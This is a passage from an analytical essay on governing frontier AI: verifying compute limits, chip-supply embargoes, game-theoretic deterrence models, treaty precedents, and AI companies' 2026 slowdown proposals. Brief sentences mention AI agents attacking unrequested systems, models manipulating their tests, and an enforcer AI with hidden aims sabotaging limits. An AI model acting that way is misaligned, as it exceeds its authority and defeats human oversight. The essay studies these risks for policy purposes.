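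Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. One method is to repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but building one could take years. A simpler method is to restrict the cables so that groups of, for example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and slow ones to everything else. This would hinder training a large model across many groups, which requires constantly exchanging huge amounts of data, but would have little effect on answering users' questions in text, which requires very little. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing anyone's code. However, the restriction would also hinder some legitimate uses, such as video.

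A cheating government with unregistered chips could split a training run across twenty sites of 5,000 chips each instead of using one site of 100,000. Each smaller site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, the government could afford it.

No single method of detecting violations has to work perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. If the six were completely independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be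 88 per cent. Real methods would sometimes fail together, for instance if a government intimidated everyone who worked at a site.

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the hardware methods are feasible in principle but unevenly developed. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate information and power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the equipment. Otherwise, a leader that ran the sensors could learn its allies' secrets and switch off their machines.

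Most of the inspectors would have to work in the leader's own country, because most of the chips are there. Scher and Thiergart imagine a crisis in which China threatens war over an American breakthrough, and the United States agrees to let China verify that American AI development is going slowly. The START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear sites, offer some precedent for such a large concession, but those two countries were much closer to equal in nuclear weapons than any two countries are in compute.

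Research is harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies some features that make inspection easier, such as the small number of people who can advance the field and their need for compute to test ideas. Inspectors could interview these people regularly, but that would achieve little once AI systems did most of the research. Scher and Thiergart think it is futile to try now to design methods that would hold up against superintelligence. The case for verification is therefore strongest for a limit that begins before AI can do most AI research by itself.

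### What the suppliers could withhold

The allies of Athens had to combine their ships to resist. Countries that supply the chip industry are better placed in one respect, because making an advanced chip takes all of the main suppliers, so a single refusal could stop production. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative on a comparable scale. Two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and the third is American. Japanese companies produce most of the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths.

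How fast an embargo would hurt depends on the product. Lithography machines already in factories would keep working for a while, so a Dutch ban would mainly prevent new factories, unless ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts. A halt at TSMC would stop most new AI chips within months, though the leader would keep the chips it already had.

If other countries kept every new chip for a year, the American share of the world's AI compute would fall from 72 per cent to 28 at the recent rate of growth. That is the most an embargo could do in a year, since those countries would need the money and electricity to use the chips. If the agreement let the world's stock grow by only 10 per cent a year, the same embargo would leave the United States with 65 per cent. A cap on chip production would therefore restrain the United States but also protect it against an embargo by its suppliers.

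Embargoes on materials have had mixed results. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials it sold to South Korea. Korean manufacturers kept their factories running by using stockpiles and other suppliers, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. When China restricted rare earths in April 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work within about two months, and supplies of these metals became a main subject of its trade talks with the United States.

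The leader could try to replace its suppliers. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and the American company Intel has lithography machines. ASML would be the hardest to replace because, as Barnett points out, new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. A leader with much better AI might shorten that time.

The United States could also put pressure on the suppliers. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in California, which gives Washington some control over where they go. The suppliers have real power, but they could use it safely only if several of them acted together and shared the burden of retaliation. An ally that let its best factories move to the leader's territory would be giving up that power, as Athens's allies did when they gave up their ships. Barnett recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated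 so that inspectors can watch it, but it also matters to the smaller members which countries it is concentrated in.

### How much punishment a pact needs

Such threats would hardly be necessary if nobody wanted to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because the winner might lose control of its system, or the few people who ran the system might become more powerful than their own government. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to.

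In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Fairly poor inspections would be enough, and the prospect of a race might be the only punishment needed.

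This depends on both governments believing in the danger. A government that doubts superintelligence would win wars has less reason to race, so its doubt does the pact little harm. The pact is harder to sustain with a government that believes in the military advantage but thinks it could easily control the system.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that can test this. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections brought the second figure below 10 per cent, it would decide not to build. But verification has to be more reliable when a state fears the technology less. If the United States put the danger of losing control at only 1 per cent, inspections would have to make it more than 99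 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence, which is probably impossible.

A state that expects to gain a lot by winning might race even if it trusted its rival completely. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this case. Each side receives a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own development and the open race begins again. This threat deters cheating as long as the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 per cent. If a successful advance were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the chance would have to be at least 83 per cent. A pact with such a state may therefore survive without bombing or sanctions, but it needs much better inspectors than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

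How governments see the danger today is hard to judge from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he fears losing the race more than winning it.

A conditional limit could win over a government that doubts the danger. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown. The signs might include models that get better at manipulating their tests, or a rapid rise in the research that AI does on its own. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary should expect never to have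 to slow down, so it gives up little by signing. But if a sign appeared, whichever country was ahead would have the most reason to deny it.

### Enforcement by AI systems

Members of a league may hesitate to punish a strong offender, and the strongest member can refuse to punish itself. *freeing thucydides*, a speculative post from discussions at a Forethought retreat, suggests that AI systems could enforce agreements between rival powers according to fixed rules. The rivals might train such a system together or hold its weights in joint custody.

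An enforcer that permanently held the world's weapons would only change who ruled. The post predicts that a single holder of hard power will emerge, whether one country outgrows the rest or all countries negotiate.

Fixed rules are also a poor fit for AI limits, because somebody has to decide how far to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If the members decide, the strongest will have the most influence over the enforcer's instructions, and if the enforcer decides, it is making policy. A rule that set the reductions in advance would avoid both problems, but it would almost certainly be too strict or too loose, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

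An enforcer with narrower powers might do better, because it could police AI training without giving anyone an army. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, sealed in a box with each AI chip, that could limit what the chip does and destroy it if somebody tampered with the box. The chips could need a licence that expired unless several members renewed it. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the device could be ready in one or two years, and that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take about another year.

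The members would still have to decide who could remove these devices. If the leader could remove them alone, they would not bind it, and if nobody could, a mistake might be permanent. Requiring two-thirds of the members to agree is a sensible compromise, though a leader with most of the chips on its territory might try to remove the devices by force. Making the enforcer more intelligent would not clearly help. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make today's systems refuse to break international agreements after a few years of work, but that this may be extremely difficult with far more capable systems. A system with hidden aims might sabotage the limits it was supposed to protect.

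### What delay is worth

Shared enforcement may be valuable even if it eventually fails. If a pact has a 3 per cent chance each year of collapsing into rule by its leader, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74 per cent. The 3 per cent is only an illustration, because we can't learn the true rate from history.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Pact survives 10 years | Pact survives 30 years |
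|---|---|---|
| 3% every year | 74% | 40% |
| 10% every year | 35% | 4% |
| 10% at first, falling by a fifth each year | 63% | 60% |
| 3% at first, rising by a tenth each year | 61% | Less than 1% |

Over thirty years, a pact's chance of lasting depends more on whether its risk of failure rises or falls than on how high that risk is at the start.

Gan gives a reason to expect a pact to pause AI development to weaken over time. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frontier, which the pause holds fixed. In the model's main example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at once, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two years. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the pact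 is worth.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 32 months, while doubling it would make the pact unworkable from the start. The inputs are illustrative, and when the pact fails, it turns back into a race, which might not end with the leader ruling the others. Still, the model suggests an agreement meant to last should stop the growth of compute as well as the training.

Equality protects a league's members from a ruler, but in the same model it also leaves them less time to respond when one of them cheats. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

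The risk also depends on when the pact begins. Barnett looks at developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how easily they could be reversed. Governments that refuse inspections could later change their minds. Chips that had spread widely would be difficult to recover, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Training such a model might take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips could run it, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If a pact started after such a model existed, its members would have to police the use of small groups of chips everywhere. They would also have to live with the suspicion that the leader had kept a copy.

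Barnett thinks nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends fairly cheap precautions now, such as keeping track of chips and developing devices to monitor them. If these made inspection cheaper and more reliable, the risk could fall over time instead of rising.

Members also need to decide what the delay is for. Finke found that no treaty in a survey of arms control and environmental agreements specified what would have to happen for its limits to end. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A pact with a constant 3 per cent risk of failing each year has an 86 per cent chance of lasting five years. At 10 per cent, the chance is 59 per cent.

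Good conditions for relaxing limits are hard to write. In tests that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too soon.

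Finke's conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. They do not specifically cover whether the strongest member had become able to rule the others. This is a serious gap, because if safety research let a government reliably control superintelligence, winning the race would be less dangerous to the winner, and the argument that racing is self-defeating would weaken. While the limits last, the members would therefore also need to train their own inspectors and settle who would control the strongest systems afterward.

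Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The clause is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. But if the leading member left, it would already have its data centres, and the others would have only four months to prepare. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, had a similar clause. The treaty restrained the United States for thirty years, including a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 2001 Washington gave the required six months' notice, and Russia, which wanted to keep the treaty, could not stop it from leaving.

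## When the strongest member is a company

The United States had no authority above it that could stop it from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Companies have governments above them, which can tax them, break them up or forbid them to make agreements with one another. So if the strongest member of a league is a company, its government may restrain it, but may also use it to gain power over everyone else.

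### Comsat gives up its majority

In 1962 the US Congress provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that would set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers held half of its shares and the public held the rest. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own the system. Comsat managed it and held the American votes, which were 60.1 per cent of the total.

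Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted very long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American share. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17 per cent between them. The United States was sure of at least 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without Comsat's support.

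But Comsat could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes in addition to Comsat's own. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least 4 per cent had to come from Europe. The Europeans had about 31 per cent and could block such a decision if nearly all of them opposed it. If members disagreed about a budget, contract or launch for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which Canada, Japan and Australia could meet without Europe. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

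These terms were temporary. Negotiations on permanent ones opened in February 1969 and took more than two years. The members based the final text on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. The 1971 agreements, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. Comsat also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979. The members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the first agreements had ruled out.

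The simplest reason the leader gave way is that it had promised to renegotiate. The United States accepted this in exchange for a quick and favourable first agreement, though it expected the later terms to be worse. But a deadline can also help the strongest member, as it helped Prussia when the German customs union came up for renewal in the 1860s. Another reason is that the United States wanted a satellite system that the whole world used, although it had the technology to build one alone. American officials hoped to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and each country had to build a ground station or let an American company build one.

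The allies had little to bargain with at first. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they didn't have the technology. Membership helped them catch up, because it gave them free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and a share of the contracts where their firms could compete on price and quality. Intelsat's members could therefore gain skills by paying into the common system, unlike the allies of Athens, who lost theirs by paying into the common fleet. The United States had already got much of what it wanted. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

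A government may also find it easier to give up a company's privileges than its own. The American government negotiated the new terms, and it may have accepted them more readily because losing the management contract hurt Comsat more than it hurt the country.

Comsat never had anything like a fleet, though. Armed forces set up their own satellites, and Intelsat's telephone relays couldn't be used to attack its members. The case is good evidence that a leader will honour an interim agreement when its security doesn't depend on the outcome. The plan nicknamed "Intelsat for AGI" would need a leader to do so when its security does.

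### The slowdown calls of 2026

The leading AI companies have no joint body like Intelsat, but some of the people who run them have called for common limits. In July 2026 employees of several laboratories signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, which put the companies in much the same position as allies deciding whether to keep their ships. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), signatory Alex Zhao of OpenAI compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

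On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a plan for AI companies and governments to coordinate. Amodei argued for acting now because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China. Amodei wrote that coordination would gain time without the companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. In that respect the plan resembled the Washington Naval Treaty, which slowed an arms race by fixing the relative sizes of the fleets.

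The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, according to a commentator's newsletter, *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Companies, unlike states, may need permission to form a league. Six days after the essay, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that customers get less for their money when the main rivals in a market agree to slower progress than competition would produce, and that antitrust law forbids such agreements. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation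 or an exemption.

The court must decide whether public replies to an essay amount to an agreement. The complaint is not frivolous. A safety pact resembles a cartel from the outside, because in both, rivals agree to offer customers less than they could. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

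The law also limits what the companies could do to a member that cheated. Athens could send ships to Naxos, but Anthropic has no lawful way to shut down a rival's data centre. If several companies joined to cut off a rival's chips, they might face another antitrust suit. A league of companies therefore needs a government to enforce its rules. This is an advantage over the Delian League, where the strongest member was also the enforcer.

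The American government's first answer was to let the companies enforce the rules themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and refers vaguely to possible future laws. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only a start.

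### Amodei's proposal for binding law

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for legislation that Amodei set out in November. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work in every frontier laboratory. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, and the law would also moderate the pace of the whole industry.

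Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that a single company can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making later models more capable, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. The difference shows how hard it is for one company to hold back alone. Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to January.

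David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. He argued that tests and audits are fixed costs that a big laboratory can afford but that would be too high for the small, specialised models many businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million would spend half.

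Sacks had made a broader accusation in September. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had set off the new debate, and Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Even if that were true, it wouldn't show whether the rules were good.

The point about fixed costs is generally correct, but it is a weaker objection to this plan because the plan's duties fall on companies that build frontier models. A firm that adapts a small model to read invoices would escape most of those duties if Congress wrote the threshold carefully. VandeHei and Allen add that some small models are also dangerous, especially ones that anybody can download and alter, so a very generous exemption would leave some dangerous models uncovered.

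Rules can protect leading companies through costs, but the wording of the waiting period could matter more. Suppose three companies build models of the same ability at the beginning of January, February and May. If each must wait 90 days before using its model for research, they resume at the beginning of April, May and August, in the same order and with the same gaps. If only the first to reach a new level has to wait, the leader resumes in April, when its closest rival has already been using its model for two months. A leading company would prefer the first version. The second would restrain the leader more, but it might also reward companies for hiding how good their models were.

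The rest of Amodei's programme would hold followers back more directly. Alongside domestic regulation, he calls for blocking chip exports to China and Chinese access to data centres abroad, and for a crackdown on copying by distillation. He wants these measures to keep autocracies behind, and doesn't present them as a way to handicap American start-ups. But distillation is one of the main ways that weaker developers of any nationality keep up, so the effect on them would depend heavily on how the law defined it.

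The best reply to Sacks is that public rules would bind the leading companies too. A government with the proposed powers could forbid Anthropic to train its next model, and Anthropic would have no vote on the decision. Elected representatives can amend even a badly drafted law, while customers have no say over a private pact. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Neither objection rules out a law that a company suggested, as long as other people write it.

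They will need to know enough to write it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, wants expertise on AI "that is not owned by AI companies". If all the testers used to work at the laboratories and hope to return, the government could have the legal power to block a model and never use it. A government could also use that power to punish companies it dislikes, so Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because Amodei, according to Basu, is a bogeyman to Trump's supporters.

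By early December Congress had passed nothing. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Cohen expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass.

Anthropic's strategy has been to adopt careful practices and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that this works better for whichever company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the race. This reasoning resembles Kindleberger's case for a dominant member. It is also convenient for a company that, according to Basu, was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion.

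### Choosing who gets the strongest model

A leading company can gain influence without any agreement, by deciding who may use its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

The stated reason was at least partly sound. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, though it was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. If Anthropic had sold the model to everybody, criminals would have had it on the same day as the hospitals and banks they attack.

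But the arrangement also let a private company decide whose software to protect first. A foreign ministry or a small country's electricity grid had no right to a place on the list. The rule that Methone had to register with Athenian officials to import its grain may have had a sensible wartime purpose, but it also gave the city a reason to stay on good terms with Athens. A company that hands out early access gets the same kind of deference, whether it wants it or not, because governments that hope to be on the next list have a reason to be careful about how they regulate it.

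Anthropic was not alone in this position for long. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. That month the US government also issued its order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Parekh writes that the government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Foreign users' access therefore depended on both the developer and the US government.

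Selective access may become more common. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If the companies withhold such models but keep using them, each company will have more access to its own models than anyone else does.

### Could a government still take over?

Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world. The company's government starts with far more force and can watch the company. If the company seems to be growing too powerful, the government can seize it or threaten to. The June order suggests this is still true in the United States, where the federal government needed only an order to take a leading company's products away from its customers.

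Forethought is much less reassuring about what happens if the government does not step in. In a company, final authority over AGI would probably rest with the chief executive or the board. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, strike a deal with them, or ignore them, and so become a dictator in practice. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with a few big shareholders. Forethought expects a government to intervene before then, but worries it would act hastily and without its allies.

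Alternatively, the government may come to depend on the company first. Like a small state that leaves inspection to the leader, a ministry that buys all its AI may end up with no staff who could do the work. Soldiers could occupy a data centre, but they could not make the engineers cooperate. A government whose cyber defences, intelligence analysis and weapons design all ran on the company's models might also hesitate to disrupt them. It might even have to rely on those models for advice on whether the company was dangerous.

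Britain's East India Company shows that both views can be right about the same firm. The trading company began collecting the taxes of Bengal in 1765 and eventually had an army of some 200,000 men. The British government came to rely on its payments, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. When it nearly went bankrupt in the 1770s, Parliament lent it money and began to supervise it, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a great rebellion in India. The state did win, but only 93 years after the company became a ruler, and an intelligence explosion might leave a state only months to do the same.

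A government also has to want to act. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and the White House accord left the companies to police themselves. If a government did seize the leading company, the country's own citizens might be safer from the chief executive, but the rest of the world would face a state with both the strongest army and the strongest AI. For other countries, that could be worse than an independent company that wants their business.

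### Spreading the ownership

One proposal is to sell shares in the leading AI company or companies to people all over the world, to prevent both dictatorship by a company's leader and a government takeover. Pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could also buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would still regulate the company and could block a dangerous product. But it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it, and the company would place many of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

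The idea relies on property rights, which have a longer record than any new institution for governing AI. If powerful people in many countries own part of the company, they have a reason to defend it, because they lose money if somebody seizes it. Share ownership is extremely unequal, but by the proposal's own rough estimate it is slightly less so than nationalisation, which would give a stake only to Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's population.

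Shares can be spread widely while a few holders keep control. The proposal's example has three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If 99 per cent of the shares had one vote each and 1 per cent had 1,000 each, the holders of that 1 per cent would cast 91 per cent of the votes. These figures are only illustrative, and the proposal says that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But founders would have a strong incentive to keep the strongest class for themselves. In the version with a single company, governments might also hold back its competitors and let it buy them up, which would deliberately create a dominant member.

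The harder problem is that Forethought counts on the government's ability to seize a company that becomes too powerful, and this proposal would make seizure as difficult as possible. The shareholders would have to restrain the company instead. Millions of small investors are badly placed to do that, because each would be tempted to free ride, like Olson and Zeckhauser's small allies. Large investors have more reason to watch the company, but many members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company, and this did not make them eager to control it.
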